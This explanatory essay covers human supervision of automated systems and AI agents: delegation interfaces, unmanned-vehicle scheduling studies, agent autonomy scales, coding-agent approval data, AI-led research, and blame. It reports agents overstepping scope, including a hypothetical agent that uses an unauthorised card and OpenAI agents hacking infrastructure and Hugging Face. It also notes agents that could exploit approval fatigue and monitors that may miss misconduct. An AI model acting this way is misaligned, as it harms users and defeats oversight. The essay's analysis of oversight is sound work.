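Here the lower level chooses u from the set of options U(θ) and tries to minimize the quantity J, where θ (theta) stands for whatever the supervisor sets. A limit shrinks U, weights change J, and a goal can do either. A fully detailed plan leaves only one option in U.

The supervisor chooses θ, and the machine then chooses u. She can therefore get only results that are best, by the machine's measure, for some θ she can set.

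Suppose a cell can run one of three plans for an hour. The supervisor sets a weight w, and the machine picks the plan that maximizes products made minus w times energy used.

| Plan | Products | Energy (kWh) | Score at w = 0.2 | Score at w = 0.5 | Score at w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 12 | 7.6 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 6.4 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| C | 9 | 11 | 6.8 | 3.5 | 0.2 |

The machine picks A when w is below 0.5 and B when w is above it. It never picks C, because C beats B only if w is below a third and beats A only if w is above 1. Going from B to C takes 3 kWh more for one more product, while going from C to A takes only 1 kWh more for another. Any weight that justifies the first step also justifies the second, so the machine picks A rather than C.

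Plan C is a reasonable choice, since no other plan makes nine products with so little energy. A supervisor who wants it can set an energy limit of 11 kWh and set w to zero. The limit rules out A, and C makes more products than B.

She has less reason to want C if the cell can alternate between plans. Running A for three hours for every hour of B would average 9.5 products and 11 kWh, which is better than C. But if the power supply can't deliver more than 11 kWh in any single hour, alternating doesn't help, and a supervisor who can set only weights can't request the best plan available to her.

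The kinds of instruction also differ in what they keep fixed when conditions change. Suppose a worn motor raises the energy C needs from 11 kWh to 13 kWh.

| Instruction | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: at least nine products, with as little energy as possible | C | A |
| Plan: run C | C | C, now at 13 kWh |
| Limit: as many products as possible within 11 kWh | C | B |
| Weights: w = 0.3 | A | A |

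Before the motor wore out, the supervisor got the same result whether she used the goal, the plan or the limit. Afterwards, the goal preserved the output, the plan the method, and the limit the energy use.

### Playbook

Miller and others developed Playbook, an interface for giving such instructions in varying detail. The name comes from team sports, where a coach can call a complicated move with one word because the players have already learned it. The central requirement in *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation* (Miller and Parasuraman, 2007) is a hierarchy of tasks that the supervisor and the machine share, so that the supervisor can delegate at whichever level suits her.

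Miller describes a prototype for planning missions with unmanned combat aircraft. The operator might select the play "airfield denial" and then give a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. The planning software already contains the general form of such a mission (flying in, attacking and flying out), so she can leave the rest to the software at this stage. As few as five selections could produce a workable plan for several aircraft.

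If she wants more control, she can open the flying-in phase and choose between a formation and a dispersed approach, or restrict the altitude at take-off. She can also specify the plan down to the individual behaviours that the aircraft's control software executes. The planner fills in whatever she leaves open.

This prototype handled plans and stipulations, and Miller expected that adding goals and prohibitions would require only modest changes. He built weights into a separate system, which decided whose messages got space on a crowded battlefield network. A commander could give requests for weather information an importance of 0.2, with an exception of 0.8 for one reconnaissance task using one satellite. The software applied the first matching rule, so commanders normally listed the most specific rules first.

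Commanders at several ranks could set weights for the same request, and each could choose how to combine a subordinate's value with their own. In Miller's example, the lowest commander gives a request 0.9. The next one up replaces that value with 0.5. The top commander gives it 0.7 and averages this with the 0.5, for a final weight of 0.6. The lowest commander's 0.9 has no effect on the result, and that commander would not learn this from the final number.

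*A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) reports three experiments that tested a simple version of Playbook. Participants supervised up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag against a team of the same size. Depending on the interface, they could call plays, send robots to waypoints by hand, or do both.

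When participants couldn't predict whether the opponent would attack or defend, the delegation interface raised their success rate and shortened the game. In the next experiment, participants did best when they could combine plays with manual control, although this slightly increased their workload. The last experiment compared eight interfaces that differed in how abstract the commands were and whether a play could apply to several robots at once. The flexible interfaces improved performance with four robots but not with eight.

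A likely reason is lack of time. An operator who divides her attention equally has 15 seconds a minute for each of four robots but only 7.5 for each of eight, and she uses some of that time to choose how to command them. *Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control*, a 2018 NASA report, notes that controlling several aircraft at once raises an operator's workload and lowers her situation awareness. The experiments also tested plays in the game the designers had written them for, so the results give little guidance about a mission that none of the plays fits.

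### Changing a scheduler's aims

In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, Clare, Cummings and colleagues at MIT let some operators change the weights in a planner's objective function during a simulated mission. The objective function is the formula a planner uses to score possible schedules, and it normally stays as its designers wrote it. The simulation had three unmanned vehicles that searched for and tracked targets, and a fourth that carried weapons.

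The operator created tasks, such as searching part of the map, but never assigned them to particular vehicles. Instead, the vehicles' software bid for each task, and the highest bidder got it. Each bid equalled the amount the task would add to the score of that vehicle's schedule. When the planner found a schedule at least 5% better than the current one, it alerted the operator, who could accept, reject or modify the new schedule. She also had to identify each target and approve every weapon launch.

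Thirty people took part, with an average age of 21. Some had a fixed objective function. Others used radio buttons to select one of five aims at a time: covering new area, carrying out the operator's search tasks, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets or saving fuel. The rest used checkboxes to select any combination of aims, which were weighted equally. Everyone completed two 20-minute missions, one with constant orders from the command centre and one with orders that changed every five minutes.

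Neither way of changing the weights significantly improved overall mission performance. But operators with checkboxes corrected the identification of unknown targets more accurately than those with a fixed function, and they rated their own performance and confidence higher than the other two groups did. Being able to change the weights didn't measurably add to operators' workload.

Radio buttons had mixed effects. In the first five minutes of the changing mission, when finding new targets was the top priority, operators with radio buttons found more targets than either other group. But they changed the aims 28.3 times on average, compared with 12.4 for checkboxes, presumably because they had to switch back and forth between aims they wanted to pursue together. Three of the ten also destroyed a target when the orders forbade it, and no one in the other groups did. Clare and colleagues treat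 this as a serious problem with the interface. The result is suggestive, but if three of the thirty operators made this error at random, all three would be in the same group about 9% of the time.

Even with the checkboxes, operators could not enter all the orders they received. Ten minutes into the changing mission, the command centre wanted them to track targets first, save fuel second and destroy hostile targets third. Operators could select any or all of these aims but couldn't rank them. Clare and colleagues had allowed only "on" and "off" because people who adjust a number tend to stay too close to its starting value. They suggest trying rankings, or settings of high, medium and low.

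The designers also used a weight as a limit. Aims that the operator had not selected normally kept a weight of 0.05, but the weight for destroying targets fell to 0 when unselected, so that the planner would not schedule attacks without permission. A weight of 0 removes the direct reward for an attack but does not forbid it. If another aim had indirectly rewarded an attack, for example because a destroyed target no longer needs tracking, the planner could still have scheduled one. An explicit limit would have prevented that, whatever the other weights.

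### Orders that fail on the way down

Some orders leave the lower level no option. In the three-plan example, a limit of 7 kWh rules out all three plans, since even B needs 8. Playbook's planner checks for this and reports, for instance, that a target is too far for the aircraft's fuel. An order can also become impossible later. Miller wanted a real-time version to keep monitoring the mission and warn the operator if headwinds or a broken part made her plan unlikely to work. Clare, Macbeth and Cummings (2012), in *Mixed-initiative strategies for real-time scheduling of multiple unmanned vehicles*, used outdoor flights to study how vehicle failures and uncertain conditions affect such a system.

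In the MIT simulation, the display listed tasks that the vehicles had left unassigned. The operator could drag one into the schedule, and the planner would try to fit it in. She could learn from this whether the task was possible, but not always why the planner had left it out. One participant complained that tasks stayed unassigned while some vehicles seemed idle.

An unstated aim is harder to detect, because the machine can follow the supervisor's instruction perfectly and still miss it. Suppose the cell has a fourth option, making nothing and using no energy, which scores 0. Once w rises above 1, all three production plans score below 0 and the machine shuts the cell down. The supervisor wanted to save energy and had not thought to ask for any production. Requiring at least eight products would have made her assumption explicit.

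The same thing could happen in the MIT simulation. When an operator selected only area coverage, the vehicles stopped actively tracking the targets they had found and ignored the search tasks she had created. That makes sense if covering new ground is all that matters, but someone who selected it might well have expected the vehicles to keep tracking those targets.

People also have aims they don't state to the experimenters. Clare and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Forest and others, in which six people planned missions for several unmanned aircraft. The instructions encouraged them to get the highest target value in the shortest time. The best plans on those two measures came from the interface where participants could not change the weights. Afterwards, participants said they had also considered risk and other factors, and they gave the highest rating to the interface with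 the most control over the weights. The lower-scoring plans may have been worse or may have served different aims, and the two measures can't show which.

Shared knowledge reduces what a supervisor has to state. A trained pilot who hears "airfield denial" doesn't need to be told to take off first. But Miller points out that an aircraft already circling should skip that step, so the software needs to apply its general knowledge to the current situation.

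Finally, a report can be too coarse to reveal a problem. In the three-plan example, A and B both score 4 when w is 0.5, so a supervisor who sees only the score can't tell whether the cell is using 12 kWh or 8. The MIT display showed the current and predicted scores on a graph, along with the share of tasks assigned at each priority. A supervisor can tell from these figures whether a schedule is better by the planner's measure, but not whether the measure omits something.

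Good performance at the lower level can also hide a problem. If one robot in the Valenciennes cell slows down, products go elsewhere and output may hardly fall, much as the automatic controllers Bainbridge described compensated for a growing fault until they reached their limit. The supervisor needs reports on anything that would make her change her instruction, including, in this case, the cell's remaining spare capacity.

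### Reaching past a level

Someone who can't get what they want through the level directly below may try to command the level beneath that one. A factory manager might bypass the supervisor and send a shuttle to a particular robot, or an operator of several aircraft might bypass the planner and steer one of them. Some evidence suggests that people find this tempting. Breaking Defense reported that, according to an expert on a US Army programme for robot swarms, people in the programme's simulations constantly wanted to interrupt. This doesn't show whether interrupting helped.

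Operators in the MIT simulation could not make the lower-level decision directly, since they could not task a single vehicle. One participant with checkboxes wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things." Tricking the planner means choosing θ to get a particular u, for example by creating a search task in the hope that a certain vehicle will take it. The operator is then still making the lower-level decision, but less reliably. As plan C shows, there may be no θ that produces the u she wants.

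One reason to let supervisors reach down to lower levels is that no designer can foresee every aim they will have. Miller, Draper and colleagues (2013) argue in *Enabling Dynamic Delegation Interactions with Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* that delegation to machines should strive for all the flexibility a human supervisor has when delegating to people. The capture-the-flag experiments support this for small teams, where plays worked best when combined with waypoints. Air traffic controllers in Valenciennes likewise resented allocations they could not reverse. Reaching down occasionally also gives supervisors some of the practice they lose by deciding only at the upper levels.

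The first argument against bypassing the supervisor is that she and the manager can each make a reasonable decision without taking the other's into account. Suppose the supervisor in Valenciennes has weakened the field of a high-power robot to keep the cell under its limit. The manager, who has an urgent order, sends several products directly to that robot, and the cell goes over the limit. The supervisor sees the overrun but not its cause, so she weakens the field of another robot and delays production further.

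Workload is another objection to direct orders. Goodrich, McLain and colleagues note in *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams* that someone managing several robots needs them to be autonomous to keep her workload tolerable. An operator who steers one aircraft stops supervising the others. With eight robots, flexible control no longer brought any benefit. Direct orders also depend on a working connection. The vehicles in the MIT design could exchange tasks and carry on if they lost contact with the ground, which they could not do if they had to wait for someone to steer them.

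Much of the damage comes from bypassing the middle level without informing it. In Playbook, the operator can specify a single waypoint, but her choice goes to the planner as a stipulation, and the planner arranges the rest of the mission around it. If u consists of two parts, a and b, and she fixes a, the lower level then solves

choose b to minimize J(a, b; θ)

with the same limits as before. If no b satisfies them, the planner can report the conflict before anything moves. In the factory, the manager's order would go through the supervisor's software, which could show both of them that the cell was about to exceed its power limit.

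If the machine would otherwise have found the best option, fixing *a* can't improve the result by the machine's own measure, *J*. An intervention that really helps must therefore make up for an aim missing from *J*, information the machine lacked, or a poor search for the best option. For instance, a supervisor who keeps sending products away from the same robot may have noticed a fault that the robot's field doesn't reflect. Adding that fault to the calculation would save her from having to intervene every time.

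## Dividing levels of decision between people and AI agents

Engineers built the planners in the last section for one kind of task, so they could fix in advance what the supervisor would set and what the software would decide. AI agents handle a wider range of tasks. A language model chooses the agent's actions and carries them out with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. The user gives instructions in ordinary language, and how much she decides depends on how the developer built the agent and on what she leaves out of her request.

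Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, use the example of someone who asks an agent to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. Her question is the strategic decision. Choosing which literature to read and whether to analyse any data is tactical, and opening a particular page or running a piece of code is operational. She can take part in several ways:

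| What the person does | Level | Her part in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Sets the goal | Strategic | Selects it |
| Edits the plan | Tactical | Changes what the agent selected |
| Approves single actions | Operational | Accepts or refuses what the agent selected |
| Reviews the result | Strategic | Gathers information for her next request |

A person who reviews the agent's report is working at the top level, even though reviewing comes last, because she compares the report with her question and may then ask a different one. Her review tells her little about the lower levels, since a report can read well even if the agent relied on a poor source. Approving every action has the opposite weakness, because each search may look sensible even if the overall plan won't answer her question.

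### Five roles for a user

Feng and colleagues define an agent's autonomy as how far its developers design it to operate without its user. They separate autonomy from capability, because a developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step. Their scale has five levels, each named after the user's role.

| Role | Who plans | Who carries out the plan | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
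| Operator | User | User, with help from the agent on request | Direct everything |
| Collaborator | Both | Both, often in parallel | Edit the plan or take over the agent's work |
| Consultant | Agent, with the user's feedback | Agent | Comment, request changes or pause the agent |
| Approver | Agent | Agent | Approve consequential actions and supply things like passwords |
| Observer | Agent | Agent | Read the logs or switch the agent off |

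The user makes the original request in all five roles, so the user always keeps the strategic decision. Between the operator and approver roles, the main change is that planning shifts from the user to the agent, and to that extent the roles correspond to levels of decision.

Other differences are in the degree of automation. Suppose the agent has to settle the format of the report. If the user is a consultant, the agent might ask what she wants the report to do. If she is an approver, it picks a bulleted document and asks her to confirm. The decision is the same, but the agent does more of it when the user is an approver, which corresponds to point 5 on Sheridan's ten-point scale.

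The approver's position is unusual for supervisory control, where a person normally gives up the lower decisions and keeps the upper ones. An approver can see the plan but has no say in it, yet she signs off some of the actions that carry it out. Her one upper-level power is to specify, before the work starts, which actions will need her approval. The observer can only switch the agent off. By the goal criterion, this is a strategic decision, like pressing the emergency stop in a factory, but it ends the work and cannot redirect it.

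A single scale hides differences between agents at the same level. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the five roles to help sort agents by risk, with stricter governance for more autonomous ones. This is a reasonable first sorting, but of two agents whose users are both "approvers", one may stop before deleting any file while the other stops only when it needs a password. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) builds its own five levels from four separate dimensions of authority, which makes it easier to see what authority a person has given up.

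The role names can also be confused with those in an older scale by Morris and others, which describe the AI's role instead of the user's. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists both sets. Morris and others use "consultant" for an AI that acts only when a person calls on it, while Feng and colleagues use it for a person whom a fairly independent agent consults.

To measure autonomy, Feng and colleagues propose running an agent on a set of tasks without help. If its success rate is too low, a user adds approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until the agent reaches the required rate. The least involvement that suffices determines its level. This fits badly with their distinction between autonomy and capability, because the same agent would get a higher autonomy rating on easy tasks than on hard ones without any change to its design. Their warning against reading too much into a difference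 of one level is more convincing, since an agent that can earn money by itself once somebody clicks "approve" is about as risky as one that needs no approval.

### Editing the plan or checking the actions

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) varied people's involvement separately at two levels, planning and execution. An agent running on the language model GPT-3.5-turbo first wrote a step-by-step plan for an everyday task, then turned each main step into one action in a simulated environment. One group of participants could edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps. A second group could check each action before it happened and accept it, comment on it or replace it with their own. A third group could do both, and a fourth could do neither. Each group had 60 to 64 people, recruited online, for a total of 248.

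Everyone worked through the same six tasks. The agent's plans were flawed for the three riskier tasks (exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill and booking a television repair) and correct for the other three (setting an alarm, booking flights and arranging a trip to Japan). The table shows how often the outcome was right in three of the tasks and on average.

| Task | No involvement | Actions only | Plan only | Both |
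|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Alarm | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Trip to Japan | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| All six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The averages don't differ significantly, but the level at which people intervened mattered in two of the tasks. In the currency task, the plan combined two transactions into one step, so the agent carried out only one of them. Editing the plan helped a few people fix this, but checking the actions didn't help. In the Japan task, the plan was fine, but the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. Checking the actions helped with this error, and editing the plan didn't. Both effects were significant, although most participants still missed the error.

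This neat separation comes partly from the study's design. Participants could not return to the plan once the agent had begun to act, so someone who noticed the missing transaction then could not add a step. He and colleagues recommend letting people correct the plan and the actions together.

Editing also made good plans worse. The researchers rated every plan from 1 to 5, and the three correct plans fell from 5 to averages between 4.3 and 4.8 after editing. A plan rated 5 can only stay the same or get worse, so any careless editing was likely to lower the average. Participants were also carrying out somebody else's request, whereas a person planning her own holiday may change a correct plan because she has changed her mind, which would be scored as damage.

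Involvement did not help people judge when to trust the agent. He and colleagues asked participants whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome, and counted their trust as calibrated if they trusted a top-rated plan or distrusted a worse one. About half of the answers in every group were calibrated. In the repair task, where the plan was flawed, 90% of the people with no involvement trusted it, as did 97% of those who could check only the actions. The plans looked right because they were orderly and covered most of what the task required, and one participant mostly left them alone because "they looked fine".

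People who took part in planning or execution were less confident about that stage, and taking part in both increased their workload. Their lower confidence might have been useful, because they readily trusted bad plans, but it didn't make their trust more accurate.

Even among the 717 cases where the plan had the top rating, 235 ended with the wrong result, usually because the agent filled in a detail incorrectly or failed to produce a valid action. Current models are far more capable than GPT-3.5-turbo, so these error rates are a poor guide to today's agents. If models now write better plans, routine editing helps less, but the remaining flaws may be harder to spot.

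### Approving and interrupting coding agents

Data from real use come mostly from Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. By default, the user has to approve each action, according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's own analysis reprinted by The Greek Courier. She can also set the agent to approve everything automatically. New users did this in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder. A summary of the same data by jc-aiwiki gives more than 40% for people with at least 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9%, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times.

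These two trends are consistent. A new user who dislikes an action can refuse it when the agent asks, so she has less need to interrupt. Once she stops approving actions, interrupting is her main way to step in. She has then moved from being in the loop, as Hobbs and Li define it, to being on it, provided she is still watching. The figures don't show whether she is watching, or at what level she intervenes, since an interruption may correct one file name or reject the whole approach.

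The comparison is also between people with different amounts of experience, and those who found the agent unreliable may have stopped using it long before their 750th session. Some of the increase in automatic approval could therefore come from these people leaving rather than from anyone changing their behaviour.

A turn is the stretch of work the agent does before handing back to the user. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth and did not jump when new models came out. Anthropic infers that the models could already handle more autonomy than users gave them. The Decoder adds that users may have set more ambitious tasks and that the product kept improving.

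Another reason to stop approving actions is "approval fatigue". Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention to what they approve. The agent is then still nominally at point 5 of Sheridan's scale, but hardly anyone is evaluating its suggestions. Feng and colleagues also worry about this rubber-stamping, and add that an agent whose aims conflict with its user's might exploit it to get risky actions approved.

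One alternative is a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent's tools can't do anything dangerous. It takes work to set up, and Anthropic notes that each new capability needs configuring. But it moves the person's decision up a level, because she sets a limit once, while she is paying attention, instead of judging hundreds of separate commands. Users can also turn off all permission prompts, which Anthropic considers unsafe in most situations.

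Anthropic has since analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people, from October 2025 to April 2026. One aim was to see whether people without formal coding experience can direct an agent through complex technical work. Sorting the interruptions in a sample that large by what the user changed would show which level of decision people actually supervise.

### Who leads AI research

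AI companies now use agents to help build the next generation of models, so their own research is a test of how far up the hierarchy agents have moved. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It added that "people still set our research priorities". People also choose which findings deserve more work and decide whether to expand, pause or release a system.

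OpenAI breaks down the tokens (pieces of text) that its coding agents produced by type of research activity. The list of activities, from the research organisation Epoch AI, runs from deciding what to work on, through designing, building, running and analysing, to communicating the findings. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output. This is the closest evidence OpenAI reports on who sets priorities, which it does not measure directly.

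The share of tokens that agents spend on code is weak evidence about who decides. A higher-level decision can be very short. "Drop this project" is only three words, but it may determine what dozens of agents do for a month. Agents could write every such instruction and still spend almost all their tokens on code. Agents can also influence priorities without making any high-level plans. If a researcher chooses between two ideas after reading an agent's analysis, she makes the choice, but the agent has done much of the work in the earlier stages of the decision.

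OpenAI's figure for how often people intervened is more informative about supervision. Over six months, they did so at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a human four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. The company also counted 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in its research organisation. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* sensibly reads this as the amount of work handed over, not the number of researchers that agents could replace.

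Anthropic's measure looks more like a scale of autonomy. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company rates its research and development on another Epoch AI scale, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, the AI performs large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, where the AI "leads", a person writes a high-level prompt and supervises while the AI does most of the task. In August 2026, Anthropic put more than 90% of the work at AL3 or above and 26% at AL4, up from less than 1% in February. It found no area of the work at AL5.

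"Leads" is a confusing word for AL4 because the person who writes the prompt still sets the aim, while Claude makes most of the tactical and operational decisions about how to achieve it. Moving from AL3 to AL4 gives the AI more of a task that a person has chosen. Moving to AL5 would also change the strategic level, because the AI would identify the problem as well as solve it. An increase from 26% to 60% at AL4 would mean much more delegation, but people could still be choosing every problem.

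Both companies report on themselves. Anthropic derived its ratings from Slack messages and other internal records, which avoid some of the problems with staff surveys. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a staff survey on model use provided little evidence about risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. A rater who relies on work records, however, may mistake a confident message for a finished task, or give too much credit to the agent that wrote the longest update. Outside raters could check a sample of the ratings.

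That may become possible. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several other organisations, with access comparable to its own employees'. For now, according to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, public knowledge of how far AI research has been automated depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies. The two companies' figures also measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show which company has delegated more.

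### Staying within scope

An agent's authorised scope is the set of permitted actions from which it chooses, written A in the earlier notation. It specifies, for example, which files the agent may change, which accounts it may use and which computers it may contact. Whoever sets the scope makes a higher-level decision than the agent does, however skilled the agent is.

An agent that acts outside that scope has in effect widened its own limit, which was a decision for the level above. This is different from doing a task badly.

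Suppose someone tells an agent to book a flight with her personal card. The card is declined, so the agent pays with her employer's card, whose details it found in an old email. The agent has met the goal, and if she reviews only the result, she sees a valid ticket. An agent that stopped and reported the declined card would look less successful, even though it respected her decision about which card to use. A more capable agent can make this problem worse, because it will find more ways around an obstacle.

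An agent may also leave its scope because nobody stated the limit clearly. The person in the example may never have mentioned her employer's card, leaving the agent to infer that it was off limits. Feng and colleagues note that it can be hard for an agent to reliably tell which actions are consequential enough to need approval. A clearer instruction would help here, but it would not stop an agent that recognises a limit and crosses it anyway.

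This is why designers don't rely on instructions alone. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure and hacked into external systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some training and temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments, which it later restored with many more restrictions. It tightened the limits on what the agents could reach rather than having people approve each action.

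People, like AI agents, optimise within the limits they are given. In August, after preliminary evidence that a model called Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI required researchers to run it only in more secure environments. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59%, but researchers shifted to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop. A limit on one class of model would therefore have been the wrong instruction if the aim had been to slow research as a whole.

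### When an AI supervises other AIs

Feng and colleagues allow an agent's "user" to be another AI. In their example, a person asks a chatbot a medical question, and the chatbot passes part of it to an agent with specialist knowledge. The chatbot is then both the person's agent and the specialist agent's user.

By the goal criterion, the chatbot adds a level if it sets the specialist's aim. Whether it removes the person from a level depends on what she did before. If she used to put each question to the specialist herself, she has handed that decision to the chatbot. If she had always asked the chatbot and it used to look up the answer itself, she has given up no decision, but her meaning can now get lost at one more step. A researcher who lets a coordinating agent divide a project among ten other agents could stay at the tactical level by reading and changing its division of the work. If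 she sees only the finished project, she has left that level, though she remains at the top one.

A monitoring AI is different because it assigns no tasks. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. An automated monitor screened every action before it happened and blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or about one in 47,000. If people have written precise rules, such a monitor only enforces their limits, like the light barrier that stops a factory robot. If it has to judge whether an action is acceptable, it sets part of the limit itself and makes decisions one level above the agents.

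At one second per decision, approving a billion actions would take about 1,700 people working full time for a month. People could never have done this, so it would be misleading to say that this monitor pushed them out of the job. The realistic alternatives to the monitor are running fewer agents or having no check before each action.

The monitoring has a stronger effect on what people find out. According to Mint, a separate system examines the agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of the highest-priority cases reach a human, or one in 2,000 of those flagged. Calling this "a human in the loop" could draw accusations of humanwashing if it implied that people check the agents' actions. The people are better described as being in a slower loop, where they can change the rules, the monitors or the agents' access based on what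 they learn.

How well that loop works depends on the cases that don't reach the people above. If the monitors miss a type of misconduct, perhaps because they run on models similar to the agents they watch, those people will see few reports and have no reason to change anything. They could discover the problem by reading a random sample of transcripts that no monitor had flagged, but not by reading the 50 most alarming cases. Sampling would take few people, because they would be estimating how often the monitors fail, not trying to catch every failure.

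## Whether deciding at a higher level makes a person responsible

Suppose one of the thousands of AI agents whose transcripts nobody reads deletes a customer's records. The customer will want to know who is responsible. The obvious candidates are the people who gave the agent its task and set up its monitors, but they decided only at higher levels, as people in supervisory control normally do, and none of them decided to delete the records.

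The argument for holding a supervisor responsible is that she set the machine's aim, could foresee how it might pursue that aim, and could have intervened. On this view, anyone who meets these three conditions is responsible for the result, even if the machine made the decision that directly caused the harm.

"Responsible" can mean that a person deserves blame, owes an explanation or has to pay for the damage. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) note that some kinds of legal liability require only fairly simple causal control over events. Criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. The argument above is mainly about blame, which is harder to justify than compensation. A manager who delegates a task to an employee can share the blame with them. A machine can't take a share, so either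 the people above it take all of the blame or some of it falls on nobody.

### Setting the aim

A taxi passenger sets the strategic aim of the trip, but nobody blames her if the driver hits a cyclist. A robotaxi passenger seems just as blameless, even though there is no driver to take the blame instead. She doesn't know how the car makes its decisions and can't do much about them, so choosing the destination isn't enough to make her responsible.

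This condition also often points to somebody above the supervisor. In the MIT simulation of unmanned vehicles, some operators could choose which aims the planner pursued, but the designers had written the formula that scored the schedules. If the planner sent a vehicle somewhere dangerous because the formula left out danger, the designers would be the ones who had set the relevant aim or failed to set it.

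### Foreseeing what the machine will do

The best-known objection to the argument is in *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which begins with the ordinary way of assigning responsibility for machines. An operating manual specifies how a machine will behave, and an operator who uses the machine accordingly accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine behaves differently, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

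A machine that keeps learning after its sale fits neither case. Matthias's example is a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The lift hasn't malfunctioned, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. The manufacturer could not predict this error, because the system had changed its own parameters after installation, and neither could the people running the building. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such a machine to be responsible for what it does, and he calls these cases the responsibility gap. He doesn't think society can realistically give up these machines.

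But the manufacturer can foresee that the lift will sometimes leave somebody waiting, even without knowing who or when. It could add a limit so that no call goes unanswered for more than five minutes. That decision is at a higher level than the lift's own decisions, and the manufacturer can make it without predicting any of them. Supervisors, too, usually choose aims and limits for a whole class of situations, so it's fair to ask what they could foresee about the class.

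Matthias anticipates part of this reply. He grants that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, but calls that "a different point". He also rejects statistical predictions, because knowing that 97% of lifts work almost perfectly doesn't guarantee that a particular lift will. This standard is too demanding, since a person who fires a gun into a crowd can't predict whom she will hit, and nobody would excuse her for that reason.

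The objection still holds when the people above the machine took every reasonable precaution and it did harm anyway. Matthias describes a similar case without a learning machine. A technician steers a vehicle on Mars by radio, with long delays and a sandstorm blocking the view, and it falls into a hole. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the loss. One could treat harm from the careful manufacturer's lift the same way, as an accident that calls for insurance rather than blame. The gap is more troubling when the harm is serious and the people above the machine profit from its use. According to The Irish Times (2023), Matthias has since argued that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

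### Being able to intervene

Matthias also doubts that people can always supervise a machine in operation. The machine may have information they lack, or it may handle too many variables too quickly for a person to follow, like the controller of 16 lifts in a 90-floor building. Requiring an expert to check every decision doesn't solve this if the machine exists because experts are scarce, as in his example of software that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas without an experienced pathologist.

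An operator with the power to intervene may lack the information, time or ability to use it well. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that people tend to blame the operator anyway. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the people behind it.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft lost its automatic protection against stalling. One pilot pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. The nose rose so far that the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned,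 so the correct action appeared to make things worse. The two junior pilots had flown mostly highly automated aircraft, so they had little practice flying by hand.

The French investigators listed several causes, including the aircraft's feedback to the crew and the crew's training. American news reports concentrated on the pilots. A US regulation likewise makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the operation of the aircraft. Elish objects that the pilot kept all of the responsibility even though automation took over much of the control.

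Operators aren't always blamed when an automated system fails. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses. A software error made it report that it had not delivered a dose when it had, so technicians repeated the treatment. By the time the story became public, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish infers that operators are more likely to become "moral crumple zones", taking the blame for a system's failure, when an accident is highly visible and the press looks for causes immediately.

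Elish's evidence consists of a few selected accidents, so it shows that moral crumple zones can occur but not how often. It also concerns how people perceive responsibility. The pilots of Flight 447 made a serious error, and Elish accepts that they had enough information to react. Operators in a crumple zone may therefore still be at fault, but the fact that they could have intervened in principle may be a poor reason to blame them alone.

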